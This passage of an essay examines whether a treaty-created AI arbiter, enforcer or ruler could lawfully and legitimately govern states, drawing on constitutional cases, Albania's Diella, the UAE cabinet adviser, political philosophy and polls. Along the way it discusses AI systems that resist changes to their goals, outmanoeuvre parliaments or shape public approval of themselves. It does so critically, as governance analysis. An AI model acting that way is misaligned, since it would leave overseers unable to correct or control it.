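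If Norland followed the same rule, a treaty could not authorise an AI enforcer to punish Norland's citizens without the trial their constitution guarantees, or an arbiter to suppress accident records that they have a constitutional right to see. Norland might still be bound to Estmark by the treaty, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state generally cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking one. The main exception is when the state obviously violated a fundamental rule about who may conclude treaties. Norland's government could therefore have to choose between violating its constitution by obeying the AI and breaching the treaty by disobeying it.

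American law also restricts delegation to private parties. A 1935 law let large coal producers and miners' representatives agree on wages and hours that would bind the rest of the industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it let some businesses regulate their competitors. A coordinating AI owned by a company would raise the same worry if the company's interests could affect the AI's rulings.

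### India's basic structure

India has a similar limit, although its constitution lists no unamendable clauses. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled, by seven votes to six, that parliament could not use its amending power to destroy the constitution's "basic structure". Several judges counted India's sovereignty and democracy as part of that structure.

Parliament responded in 1976 with an amendment declaring that its power to amend had no limits. The court struck down that declaration in *Minerva Mills v. Union of India* (1980), reasoning that a body with a limited power cannot use that power to make it unlimited. This is close to the German rule against *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, although the Indian judges were restraining their own parliament rather than an international body. If a parliament may not make its own power unlimited, it presumably may not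 give unlimited power to an AI system either.

The Dutch constitution is less strict. It allows parliament to approve a treaty that conflicts with the constitution if two thirds of the votes cast are in favour.

### How the five roles would fare

No court has ruled on a treaty that gives public power to an AI system, so any application of these tests is a prediction. The results depend mostly on the system's role.

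| Role | Likely to be lawful? | Main condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Almost everywhere | Officials must still decide for themselves |
| Translator | Usually | It needs legal authority if its version binds courts or regulators |
| Arbiter | Often | The treaty must define the disputes and let states leave |
| Enforcer | Sometimes | Its penalties need clear limits and cannot override constitutional rights |
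| Ruler | Almost nowhere | It decides the extent of its own powers |

The treaty's wording could matter as much as the system's role. A court can apply the limits of a power to "settle disputes about the reporting of AI accidents", but a power to "take any measure necessary for safe AI" would probably count as a blanket empowerment in Germany, even if the treaty called the system an arbiter.

Whether a transfer is lawful also depends on who receives the power. Germany's constitution permits transfers of sovereign powers to the EU and to intergovernmental institutions, and an AI system is neither. So Germany would have to join an organisation that used the system, and that organisation would legally hold the power. Its officials could then be responsible for rulings the system wrote.

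Advisory systems pass these tests easily because they have no legal power, but for the same reason a court may have nothing to review if officials come to follow the advice automatically. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, object that governments already use algorithms to allocate welfare and assess criminal risk without a clear basis in legislation. They regard these as acts of rule, which need authorisation from the people and their representative institutions. They would also let local bodies such as tenant councils refuse a system. Their theory, which draws on early Protestant political thought, goes well beyond what courts now require, but it identifies a gap in tests based only on formal powers.

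### The American case for regulation by algorithm

*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) makes the best-developed argument that government by algorithm can be lawful. It considers machine-learning systems that would decide individual cases or choose regulations for a US agency, and concludes that existing law can accommodate both.

Congress may give an agency power to make rules if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. This test is easy to meet. Courts have accepted an instruction to act in the "public interest", and the Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking an intelligible principle only a couple of times, both during the New Deal. A machine-learning system needs an objective function, a formula that scores possible results. Coglianese and Lehr reason that if a phrase as vague as "public interest" is enough, a precise formula must be too.

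*Carter* is a harder obstacle, because delegation to a machine might seem even worse than delegation to a private person. They answer that an algorithm has no business interests of its own and optimises whatever officials tell it to. Officials also keep control, since they can reject a rule, change the formula or "pull the plug". Courts already let agencies rely on measurements. The Federal Communications Commission used audience figures from a private company, Arbitron, when it limited how many radio stations one owner could have. A court accepted this because the Commission alone decided whether a combination of stations served the public interest.

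In individual cases, the government must also follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's property or benefits. Courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the cost of further safeguards. The Supreme Court accepted a process for disability benefits in which appeals reversed 3.3 percent of decisions, and another court called an error rate of 74.6 percent "unacceptably high". Judges have disagreed about rates in between. One court called 18.96 percent "slight", while a dissenting Supreme Court justice treated 11.67 percent as a high risk. Coglianese and Lehr expect courts to accept an algorithm with an error rate below 5 percent.

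Coglianese (2021) suggests in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that algorithms might prove "more faithful agents of democratic institutions" than human officials. This is plausible for a system that optimises a formula its agency wrote, but less so for a language model, whose aims engineers do not write directly.

Coglianese and Lehr argued in 2017 that an agency could adopt algorithms without explicit permission from Congress. They relied partly on *Chevron*, the doctrine that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. An agency can still argue that its statute permits algorithms, but judges now decide for themselves whether it does.

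### Where that argument stops

Coglianese and Lehr were writing about one government using a tool under its own officials. Several of their steps fail for a coordinating AI.

They assumed that an algorithm could not write a regulation from nothing, and that people would give it a list of possible rules to choose from. Language models can now draft the whole list, which would leave an official's signature as the main remaining control. If a system proposed 400 rules a week, a minister who spent a full 40-hour week on them would have six minutes for each. The signature might be formally valid, but the minister would not have the kind of control the argument depends on. The scholars concede that officials may be unable to supervise very fast systems in real time, though they could still change or disable one afterwards.

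A system that binds several states weakens that control further. Suppose twelve states share an arbiter, and eight must agree before anyone can change its aims or suspend it. Norland's officials would need seven other governments to agree before they could correct a ruling that harmed only Norland. They could leave the treaty, which might satisfy the German court, but they could not suspend the arbiter on their own. No single legislature would supply the guiding principle either, and twelve parliaments might ratify the words "fair and safe" but each mean something different by them.

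The claim that an algorithm has no self-interest is weakest when a private company trains and maintains the algorithm, because the company may want to please a large customer, protect its home government or sell the next version. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a phone and internet subsidy fund that a private company helps to run, because the company was subordinate to a public commission. States could arrange a coordinating AI in the same way, with a public body that approves each version and can replace the supplier. But if the public body could not inspect the model or find another supplier, the company would not be subordinate in practice.

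The error test is also hard to apply to an arbiter. An official hearing a disability benefits appeal can examine new medical evidence and find that the original decision was wrong. There is no comparable way to show that an arbiter was wrong to put Estmark's security ahead of Norland's openness. A court could measure how often the system misread a date or a statute, but not how often it chose the wrong aim.

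### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian government introduced Diella, an AI system with the title of minister, to handle public procurement. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*, reports that the state's information-society agency had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Prime Minister Edi Rama said Diella would gradually take over decisions on public tenders, to keep corruption out of them.

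Diella is not a minister in the ordinary legal sense. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for parliament, and only adult citizens are. The president's decree instead made Prime Minister Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister, so Diella is legally closer to his tool than to his colleague. This avoids delegating power to a machine, but it also puts a system meant to prevent political favours under the country's most powerful politician. *Albania's AI Turn* (Hasanaliaj, 2026) centres on who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. The decree formally puts Rama in charge, but a losing bidder would also need to know whether a person or the software had rejected the bid.

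A year after the appointment, the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation undercuts the idea that software removes human interests from a decision, because people with interests still build the software and choose its data. It is not evidence that Diella's own output was corrupt. Rama has continued to defend the project, telling the UN General Assembly on September 25, 2026 that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

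### The Emirati cabinet's adviser

The United Arab Emirates chose the more modest title of advisory member. Its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the cabinet and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies in that role from January 2026, according to The Mainstream's *UAE’s National AI System to Join Cabinet as Advisory Member from 2026*. On September 2, 2026 the cabinet approved a Cabinet AI Adviser made up of 32 specialised assistants. They analyse policies and legislation, make recommendations to ministers and follow up on how officials carry out decisions, according to Al Amir (2026) in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*. The adviser also connects each new topic to earlier cabinet decisions and presents a final recommendation on it, according to The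 National (2026).

Ministers remain responsible for what they decide. Under the Emirati constitution, they answer collectively to the president and the Supreme Council, which consists of the rulers of the seven emirates. They do not depend on the confidence of an elected parliament, so they are accountable to rulers more than to voters.

As described, the adviser would pass nearly every test of delegation. A second measure is harder to classify. According to the Dubai Media Office, the cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with support from AI agents and the adviser, "within a governed framework", to ensure continuity and speed. That phrase could describe software that only prepares and publishes what ministers have approved, which is clerical work. It could also describe software that can issue decisions on matters ministers have not considered, in which case they have delegated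 part of their power.

The UAE cabinet expanded the project on November 25 by approving another platform, FedAI, as part of a plan to build the "fastest, most efficient government", according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

Both systems serve a single government that can change or abandon them, so neither is a precedent for putting AI above states. They also show that a title is a poor guide to legal power. Albania's "minister" operates under the prime minister's responsibility, while the Emirati "adviser" takes part in every stage of cabinet business, from first analysis to follow-up.

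### Changing the constitution

A proponent can reply that these are obstacles only for today's governments, since a country that wants a coordinating AI can amend its constitution. In many places this is correct. Irish voters amended theirs in 1972 so that Ireland could join the European Communities. The US Constitution now protects only each state's equal vote in the Senate from ordinary amendment, so two thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states could authorise an AI arbiter, and perhaps even an AI ruler, if the states kept that equal vote.

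Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution forbids amendments that affect its core principles, so even a unanimous parliament could not remove them. The Federal Constitutional Court described the democracy this article protects as one in which citizens face no "inescapable political power which they are fundamentally incapable of freely determining". An AI ruler that voters could neither choose nor remove would be such a power.

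The German people might be able to hand over power that their parliament cannot. The court held that only their direct decision could take the country into a European federal state, and the constitution allows the people to replace it with a new one that they freely adopt. But the court left open whether principles such as human dignity and equality would bind the people even then. Permission to join a federal state would also not settle whether they could accept an AI ruler, because Germans would still vote in a federal state.

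In India, no text lists the features that make up the constitution's basic structure, so proponents could not be sure an amendment was valid until the Supreme Court ruled on it, possibly after the AI system was already operating.

A treaty among many states would have to satisfy the constitution of each. Negotiators could leave out countries with strict constitutions, such as Germany and India, but the system would then coordinate much less of the world. To include these countries, negotiators would probably have to write the treaty to suit the strictest constitutions. It would give the AI defined powers with no authority to extend them, and give each state a right to leave.

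## If it governed well, would it have the right to govern?

A treaty could satisfy every constitution, and people might still ask why they ought to obey the AI it created. The question is hardest to answer when the system works. Even if the AI that serves Norland and Estmark is safe, pursues the aims both countries agreed on, and settles disputes better than any human court, it might still lack the right to settle them.

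### Government as a service

Scott Alexander's defence of handover is the most direct argument that governing well is enough to give an AI the right to govern. He treats the state as a service provider, which people may automate like any other. The argument needs three premises: that governments exist to provide things such as safety, roads and fair courts; that nobody has a right to go on providing a service merely because they always have; and that an AI would provide these things better. If all three are true, people who insist on human officials are choosing more crime and slower courts in order to keep humans in office.

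Human governments are in a weak position to object. Hardly anyone consented to the state they were born in, and many people support theirs mostly because it keeps order and pays pensions. Alexander's AI also would not seize power, since people would choose to hand power over to it.

But someone with a complaint about a phone company can switch to another or go to a regulator. A country that gave its whole government to an AI would have no other supplier to switch to and no regulator above the AI. Customers also know what they want from a phone company, whereas much of politics is deciding what a government should provide. Norland and Estmark want different services, so better service cannot settle whether to publish the six disputed items in the accident record.

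*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) points out that people have recognised a state's authority partly because belonging to it gave them identity, protection and meaning. An AI could take over the protection, but it is hard to see how it could give people identity or meaning.

### Raz's arbitrator

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed a more careful argument in the 1980s. On his "service conception", someone has authority over you if you are likely to act better on the reasons you already have by following their instructions than by deciding for yourself. In his example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator expect a decision based on the reasons that already apply to them, and afterwards they should act on the decision instead of reopening the argument.

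Suppose Norland has to decide whether each of 100 new AI models is too dangerous to release. Its officials would judge 80 of them correctly, the coordinating AI would judge 95 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on 23 models, and the AI would be right about 19 of those. If the officials followed their own view whenever they disagreed with the AI, they would still get only 80 right. Unless they can tell which four of the disputed cases they are right about, officials who want to protect the public should follow the AI even when it seems wrong to them.

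This kind of authority can vary by person and by subject. Raz observed that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, because she knows more about them than the government does. In the same way, the AI could have authority on model safety over Norland's officials but not over Estmark's, if Estmark's experts were better than the AI at judging it. Raz also made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. If a nation's choice between openness and secrecy is such a matter, his theory gives the AI no authority over the six items, however good its decisions would be.

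Someone also has to know that the AI was right about 95 models. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a system much like this one. It is far more capable than any human institution and has a limited role above national governments, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Humans can override it and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost assumes that it at least tries to do its job.

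Rost considers Raz's theory the most promising defence of such a system, because people could check its results without having to follow its reasoning. Legislators already judge central banks this way. But such a system might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. Even in the simple example, if Norland never releases the models that the AI rejects, nobody finds out whether they were dangerous. The system could also predict and influence the measures by which people judged it.

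### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund denies that knowledge gives anyone a right to command. He starts from the premise that power over other people needs a justification that every reasonable person subject to it could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are and what counts as a good result, so "I know best" is not such a justification, even when it is true. Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy".

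The Supreme Court of Wisconsin came close to the same view in 2016. It allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. It required warnings about the program's limits, and it let the predictions inform a sentence but not determine it. Later research found COMPAS no more accurate than untrained volunteers. But as Rost notes, greater accuracy would not have given the program the right to decide who goes to prison.

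Estlund accepts that authority can exist without actual consent. In one of his examples, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and orders a passenger to help the injured. The passenger cannot escape the duty by refusing, because refusing would be wrong. A proponent could say the same about a coordinating AI in a pandemic, if it alone could organise the response in time. This is a good argument for emergency powers, but the flight attendant's authority ends when everyone is safe, and it never covered the passengers' other affairs.

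### The kind master

Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of the republican idea of freedom, holds that people are free only if nobody has an uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives. On his view, an enslaved person with a gentle master is not free, even if they go years without a blow or a harsh order, because the master could interfere at any time and nobody could stop it. By this standard, people would be unfree under an AI enforcer stronger than every government, even if it never misused its power.

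Legal limits on the AI's power would not answer this objection. According to Rost, the usual republican remedy is to restructure an institution's oversight or replace its officials, but neither change removes domination that comes from the gap in ability itself. A parliament's legal right to override the AI would be of little use if the AI could always outmanoeuvre the parliament.

Other philosophers reject Pettit's premise. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, thinks that removing every possibility of interference is neither feasible nor desirable. He understands liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. By that standard, a reliably benevolent AI might leave people very free, and the objection would depend on how reliable the AI is.

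A republican argument also supports the AI, because weak states already live under the uncontrolled power of strong ones. If Norland had ten times Estmark's army, an AI that restrained both might only give Estmark a new master, but the new one would treat both countries alike. Pettit's objection would still apply, though Estmark might reasonably consider the change an improvement.

### Equality that people can see

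Thomas Christiano, another democratic theorist, begins with the idea that people are moral equals whose interests differ and whose judgment tends to favour their own side. They will therefore disagree about whether a policy treats them equally. Institutions must treat them as equals in a way they can recognise for themselves, and an equal vote does this because the loser of an election can count the ballots and see that each had the same weight.

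Suppose an AI gives exactly equal weight to the interests of every citizen of Norland and Estmark, but only the AI can confirm this. Lazar argues that people who cannot tell whether others treat them as equals do not have an equal relationship with them. That seems too strong for a single decision, since a lottery can be fair even if nobody watches the draw. It is more convincing for a permanent relationship with a ruler, in which people would have to live with the doubt.

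### Rule that people cannot follow

In 2016 the legal philosopher John Danaher used the word "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. He argued that legitimate public decisions require procedures that people can take part in and understand, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding. In his view, algocracy therefore threatens legitimacy even if its decisions are good. He considered resisting such systems or finding ways to live with them, and doubted that either would fully succeed.

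Lazar defines power as a one-way ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. He says that anyone who governs must answer for what they use power for, how they use it, and who gave them the right. Good results answer only the first question. The second concerns limits, consistent rules, fair hearings and the chance to challenge a decision. For the third, he assumes that the people must have authorised the power democratically.

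People must also be able to tell whether the answers are true. Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 litter wardens. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger tells you to pick up litter that you did not drop. If the stranger is a warden, you have some reason to obey, but nobody, including the stranger, can prove that he or she is one. The town tried to create an authority but failed because it appointed the wardens in secret.

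Rulers therefore owe explanations to the whole political community as well as to the people whom a decision affects. They need not explain every decision to everyone, but their explanations must let a reasonably competent citizen work out whether the system stays within its limits and still has the people's permission. Otherwise, citizens could not know when to withdraw that permission.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that AI might produce more consistent laws than people do, which could strengthen the rule of law. But it also argues that AI-made rules that were neither general nor public would be arbitrary power rather than law. Even if all its decisions were right, an enforcer that issued a secret rule for each case could leave Estmark's citizens unable to plan their lives around them.

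### If people could understand it

Suppose engineers made the system fully understandable to any patient reader. That would remove some of these objections and leave others.

| Objection | What a fully understandable system would change |
|---|---|
| Estlund: knowing best gives no right to command | Nothing |
| Pettit: an uncontrolled power to interfere makes people unfree | Nothing, unless people could also stop the system |
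| Christiano: people must be able to see that institutions treat them as equals | They could see how it weighed their interests, but would still lack an equal say |
| Danaher: people must understand public decisions and take part in them | They would understand the decisions without taking part |
| Lazar: rulers owe the public explanations | It could meet this duty, but would still need democratic authorisation |

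Rost doubts that engineers could get this far with a superintelligence. He distinguishes opacity, in which people lack the tools to see a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, in which they can see all of the reasoning but still cannot follow it. Better tools may remove opacity, but he expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible because much of its advantage would come from reasoning in ways that people cannot. If its designers restricted it to human ways of thinking, it would lose that advantage.

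This may overlook the difference between finding an answer and justifying it. An AI might reach a compromise by a process nobody can follow and then defend it with reasons anyone can check. Norland and Estmark could confirm that only six items are on both their lists without knowing how the AI compared the lists. Such reasons help less when several answers are defensible. If the AI could write an equally good opinion for each of four rulings on the six items, the opinion it published would not explain why it chose that ruling over the other three.

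Rost judges his imagined system on six criteria: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from domination, limits on scope, and resilience when something fails. He finds that it would fail four of them however engineers built it. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, with independent reviewers enforcing the limits of its mandate and several AIs in use so that one failure would not bring everything down. He thinks fixing the failures on legitimacy and domination would require new political theory.

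He also finds that the checks on a superintelligence would fail together, because each would depend on whether the overseers could judge the system's work. The checks on human institutions work separately, so a central bank that explains itself badly still has to answer to legislators, who can replace its governor.

An obvious objection is that Rost rigs the result by taking his tests from democratic theory and applying them to a ruler that is superhuman by definition. He replies that existing institutions get varied results, so the tests do not simply fail everything. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligence must satisfy them, and somebody who cares only about outcomes could reject several. His argument is therefore best read as addressed to people who already accept democratic principles, including most of those a coordinating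 AI would have to persuade.

### Could a people authorise an AI?

The objections that remain even with full understanding mostly concern permission, and one reply is that people could vote to give it. Erman and Furendal (2023), in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction*, say a vote would work only up to a point. They distinguish bodies that citizens authorise directly, such as parliaments, from bodies to which a parliament delegates limited tasks, such as a benefits office. An AI could perhaps become a delegated body, but it could not replace the parliament, because the people who must live by a community's rules should decide its aims together as equals.

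In their scheme, delegated bodies make administrative decisions and do not coerce anyone themselves. An adviser or a translator fits that description well. An arbiter fits it if governments carry out its rulings, but an enforcer that imposes penalties on states does not.

A critic can point out that voters already authorise members of parliament to decide for them. Erman and Furendal answer that this comparison assumes an agenda is already in place, but people must decide the agenda together. This answer is incomplete, because members of parliament also help to set the agenda. A better answer might be that members of parliament belong to the community they govern, live under its laws, and face opponents who may replace them at the next election.

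Much therefore depends on whether the decision is permanent. Norland's voters would still be setting the agenda if they renewed an AI's mandate every five years after a real debate, but if they gave up control for good, their grandchildren would never get to set it. This sharpens the worry about consent that Teslo raised in the dispute over handover.

Zhou argues that a people has no single will for an AI to carry out, because every person and every group is a coalition of competing wills. In his view, a permanent settlement therefore creates "permanent losers" who are right to reject it. He writes, "I do not consent." One person's refusal cannot defeat a democratic decision; if it could, no election would bind the losing side. But losing voters accept the result partly because they may win next time, and a permanent handover would remove that reason.

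A country could also lose control without ever voting for a handover. Rost describes legislatures that see an AI doing well in one field and sensibly give it another, then others. It would gain more during crises, because few people would object afterwards to an intervention that had worked. Even if every transfer were democratic, Norland's parliament could end up with little left to decide. To resist this, its members would have to say that governing themselves is valuable even when they do it worse than the AI would. That view has precedent, since people in many colonies wanted independence without first establishing that their own officials would be more efficient.

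### A standard for global institutions

Most of these theories concern a state and its citizens. International bodies usually claim less power, so they may need less to justify it. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) proposed the best-known standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the Security Council. They say that a legitimate institution is morally justified in making rules and trying to get people to comply. Those people have a reason to follow the rules, or at least not to obstruct them, whether or not they like each one.

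Buchanan and Keohane look for a standard of legitimacy that people with different moral views could share, one that demands less than full justice but more than serving states' interests. States disagree about what justice requires, and if each supported only its own ideal institution, they would end up with none. But an institution can serve a state's interests and still have no right to rule.

Their standard combines several requirements, which a coordinating AI could meet to different degrees.

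| Requirement | What it would mean for a coordinating AI |
|---|---|
| Democratic states continue to consent | Their parliaments can review their membership and end it |
| It is minimally acceptable morally | It does not persistently violate basic human rights |
| It brings a comparative benefit | It does better than any alternative that states could realistically set up |
| It has integrity | It follows its own procedures and pursues the goals it announces |
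| It supports informed criticism | It supplies reliable information, and outsiders can challenge and change its goals |

The comparison in the third row should include human institutions that use AI. If a panel of judges with good software could settle disputes over accident records nearly as well as an AI arbiter, the arbiter would add little. Proponents often compare a future AI with today's institutions, which makes the AI's benefit look larger.

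The last requirement may be the hardest to meet. Buchanan and Keohane regard global institutions as new and still changing, so they want continuing outside criticism to lead these institutions to revise their goals. Goertzel's AI Nanny would fail this requirement because it would strongly resist changes to its goals. An arbiter with revisable goals could meet it, but only if journalists, scholars and rival governments had information that did not come from the arbiter. An AI ruler would also fail the first requirement, because no parliament could effectively withdraw its consent.

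In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Erman and Furendal (2024) object to judging such arrangements mainly by their outcomes, because the procedure matters too. Their 2023 essay compares the EU's rules for AI with Microsoft's. The two promise very similar things, including fairness, privacy and transparency, and Microsoft's might have more effect. But citizens can trace only the EU's rules back to people they elected, through what the essay calls a chain of legitimacy.

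The same reasoning applies to a coordinating AI that a company runs. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal accept that technology companies can strengthen accountability and transparency, but conclude that the companies lack the right kind of authority to make global governance democratic. Logging, inspecting and publishing every ruling would make a company's system answerable, but would not give it the authority to govern.

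### Whose consent counts?

Suppose Norland is a democracy, Estmark is a dictatorship, and both governments sign a treaty accepting an AI's authority. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that the consent of states is enough for legitimacy, partly because many states are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights. If Estmark's dictator has no right to speak for its people, the dictator cannot pass that right on to an AI by signing the treaty.

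Counting only democracies avoids this problem, but the AI would then govern Estmark's people with only foreigners' consent. A worldwide vote would include everyone, but Buchanan and Keohane consider it unrealistic to hold global institutions to the democratic standards that people apply to states. Their own standard protects people in dictatorships only through its other requirements, such as basic rights and real benefits. In a later lecture, Keohane adapted the standard to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public.

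The AI's power over Estmark's government needs a different justification from its power over Estmark's people. Norland does not need permission from Estmark's citizens to object when their government builds an AI that could kill Norlanders. A rule against building such an AI protects outsiders, and the dictator's signature can bind the government to it as a promise. If the AI enforcing that rule also monitored private citizens or decided which records they could read, it would need a justification addressed to them, which the dictator could not provide. The same system might therefore have a right to do less in Estmark than in Norland.

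Dictatorships would also help to control the system that governs the democracies. In the earlier group of twelve states, eight must approve a change to the AI's aims, so five dictatorships could together block any change. Norland's voters could trace the AI's authority back to their own parliament, but unelected governments could stop its aims from changing. Leaving the dictatorships out would solve this, but a treaty on superintelligence would then exclude China, one of the two states that most need restraining.

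Democracies, too, can consent without having a real choice. Buchanan and Keohane observe that states have to belong to the World Trade Organization to take part effectively in the world economy, though membership means accepting many intrusive rules. A poor country may sign because staying out would do its economy too much harm. A coordinating AI that controlled access to advanced chips could put every small state in that position.

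The freedom to stay out of agreements matters a good deal in Christiano's own view of international law. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, explains that under this view a law would be illegitimate if states had equal votes but unequal stakes in it. For example, an island that rising seas may cover has more at stake in a climate rule than a country in the mountains. Christiano's alternative to global democracy has an advantage here because states may decide for themselves which agreements to enter. An AI that no state could refuse would remove that advantage.

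### What people say about being governed by AI

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an early experiment on these questions in 2020. They asked 572 people to judge decisions made by EU politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. Participants rated politicians alone highest for giving citizens a say. They saw no difference between politicians alone and politicians with AI in the quality of the process or the results, but tended to consider AI alone illegitimate.

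A 2021 survey by IE University in Spain found more enthusiasm. It asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they felt about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. The idea was supported by 51 percent of Europeans and 75 percent of respondents in China, while 60 percent of Americans opposed it. Respondents may have been judging their politicians as much as AI, so it is hard to know how many wanted an AI in parliament rather than just fewer members.

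American opinion in 2026 is clearly hostile to the larger proposals. In November, *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reported a poll in which Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies describe as success.

| Topic of the question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Who should make major decisions | Humans should make all of them | 68% |
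| A future run by AI | View it negatively | 67% |
| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | Reject it | 59% |
| A button that would stop AI from advancing | Would push it | 58% |
| Superintelligent AI agents | Want none to exist | 45% |

With a sample of this size, chance alone would usually shift a result by only about two points, so majorities of American adults would almost certainly give the first four answers. It is less clear what respondents had in mind. "A world run by superintelligent AI" describes a ruler, and somebody who rejects it might be happy for an AI to arbitrate disputes over accident records. Teslo stresses that people were rejecting hopeful futures rather than disasters, which makes the poll especially relevant to an AI that governs well. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a separate September poll in which half of the voters surveyed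 thought AI was moving too fast.

Results on this scale would be a practical problem even for a flawless system. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that a perfectly benevolent AI could still face a crisis of perceived legitimacy. He notes that social media gave far more people a way to publish and organise, yet the public came to question why a few companies should set the rules for speech.

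Abiri thinks governments can improve acceptance by making the rules for AI in institutions that people already trust, explaining them in forms that people know, and offering a real chance to challenge decisions. He warns that a single global settlement rarely wins recognition everywhere, and suggests adding local rules on top of any shared ones. The more Norland and Estmark adapted the coordinating AI to their own institutions, the more readily their citizens might accept it, but the less it would coordinate.

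### Why acceptance is not enough

People can accept power for bad reasons. Abiri describes research by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021) in which giving policies an orderly legal form made people in China see them as more legitimate, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This was true even of online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect. Clear rules are better than arbitrary ones, but publishing them does not give censors the right to silence people.

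An AI could also influence the opinions that people later cite in its favour. Suppose 40 percent of Norlanders approve of the arbiter when it starts work and 80 percent approve five years later. They may have seen it settle disputes well. Or they may have spent five years getting their news and advice from the same system, or forgotten how to manage without it. The survey figure would be the same in each case, but it would count in the arbiter's favour only if people approved because it had settled disputes well.

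Even honest and well-informed approval is different from authorisation. Survey respondents do not debate the question with fellow citizens, take responsibility for the result or set terms that the AI must keep. If four fifths of Norlanders admired a retired judge, the judge would still have no power to decide a case.

No people has yet authorised a coordinating AI, whereas even an unpopular court can point to a constitution or a vote that gave it the job. On democratic theories such as Lazar's, governing well would not make up for the lack of authorisation.

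## Who would answer for its mistakes?

A coordinating AI would sometimes be wrong, even if the parliaments of the countries it served had authorised it. Suppose it arbitrates for Norland and Estmark and mistranslates one word in an accident report, so it rules that a small Norland power company hid the accident. Both governments suspend the company's licence, and the company goes bankrupt. Two months later an engineer finds the error. The owner wants someone to explain the ruling, someone to correct it and someone to pay.

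### One wrong ruling, four excuses

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Publishing information is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it. The consequences can be mild, such as the reversal of a decision, or indirect, as when an ombudsman who cannot punish reports to a parliament that can. But if the judgement can have no consequences, Bovens does not count the relationship as accountability.

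The AI can write the owner an explanation, but it has no money to pay compensation and no career to lose. Retraining it might prevent another mistranslation, but that would help future companies more than this one. Only the people and institutions around the AI are left to answer for the mistake, and each can blame another.

| Party | Its part in the ruling | Its excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the model | The operator used it on documents unlike those in the tests |
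| Operator | Ran the model and supplied the report | The developer's model mistranslated the word |
| Founding states | Approved the system and its rules | The operator had the job of checking its work |
| Officials | Suspended the licence | The founding states' treaty told them to obey |

All four excuses could be partly true. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and writes that an organisation's conduct often results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can deal with it by holding the whole organisation liable, blaming the person at the top, blaming every member, or judging each member by their own actions.

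The owner would find it simplest to sue the organisation, but states usually give international bodies immunity from national courts. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, American courts upheld the UN's immunity and dismissed the victims' case. It is hard to blame the person in charge when a dozen states share the arbiter and each has its own minister. Blaming every state would be unfair to one that had voted against using the model. Judging individuals is the fairest method, but the mistranslation may have come from the combined effect of millions of training examples rather than from anyone's decision.

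The owner also needs a forum. Norland's parliament can question its own ministers, but not Estmark's officials or a foreign developer. If only states can bring cases to the arbiter's governing council, the owner cannot appear there either. States have the opposite problem of too many forums, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Norland's parliament might condemn the system if it kept a record secret, and Estmark's might condemn it if it released that record, so no ruling would satisfy both.

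A mistranslation is an error, but any realistic treaty would have to accept some errors. If the treaty allowed up to 1 percent of rulings to be wrong, the developer could correctly reply that the system had performed as agreed, though this would not settle what anyone owes to a person ruined by a wrong ruling.

### How two countries corrected their own mistakes

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long it can take to correct mistakes, even within one democracy. From 2015 to 2019, the government used automated data matching to reclaim welfare payments. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview by the royal commission that investigated the scheme.

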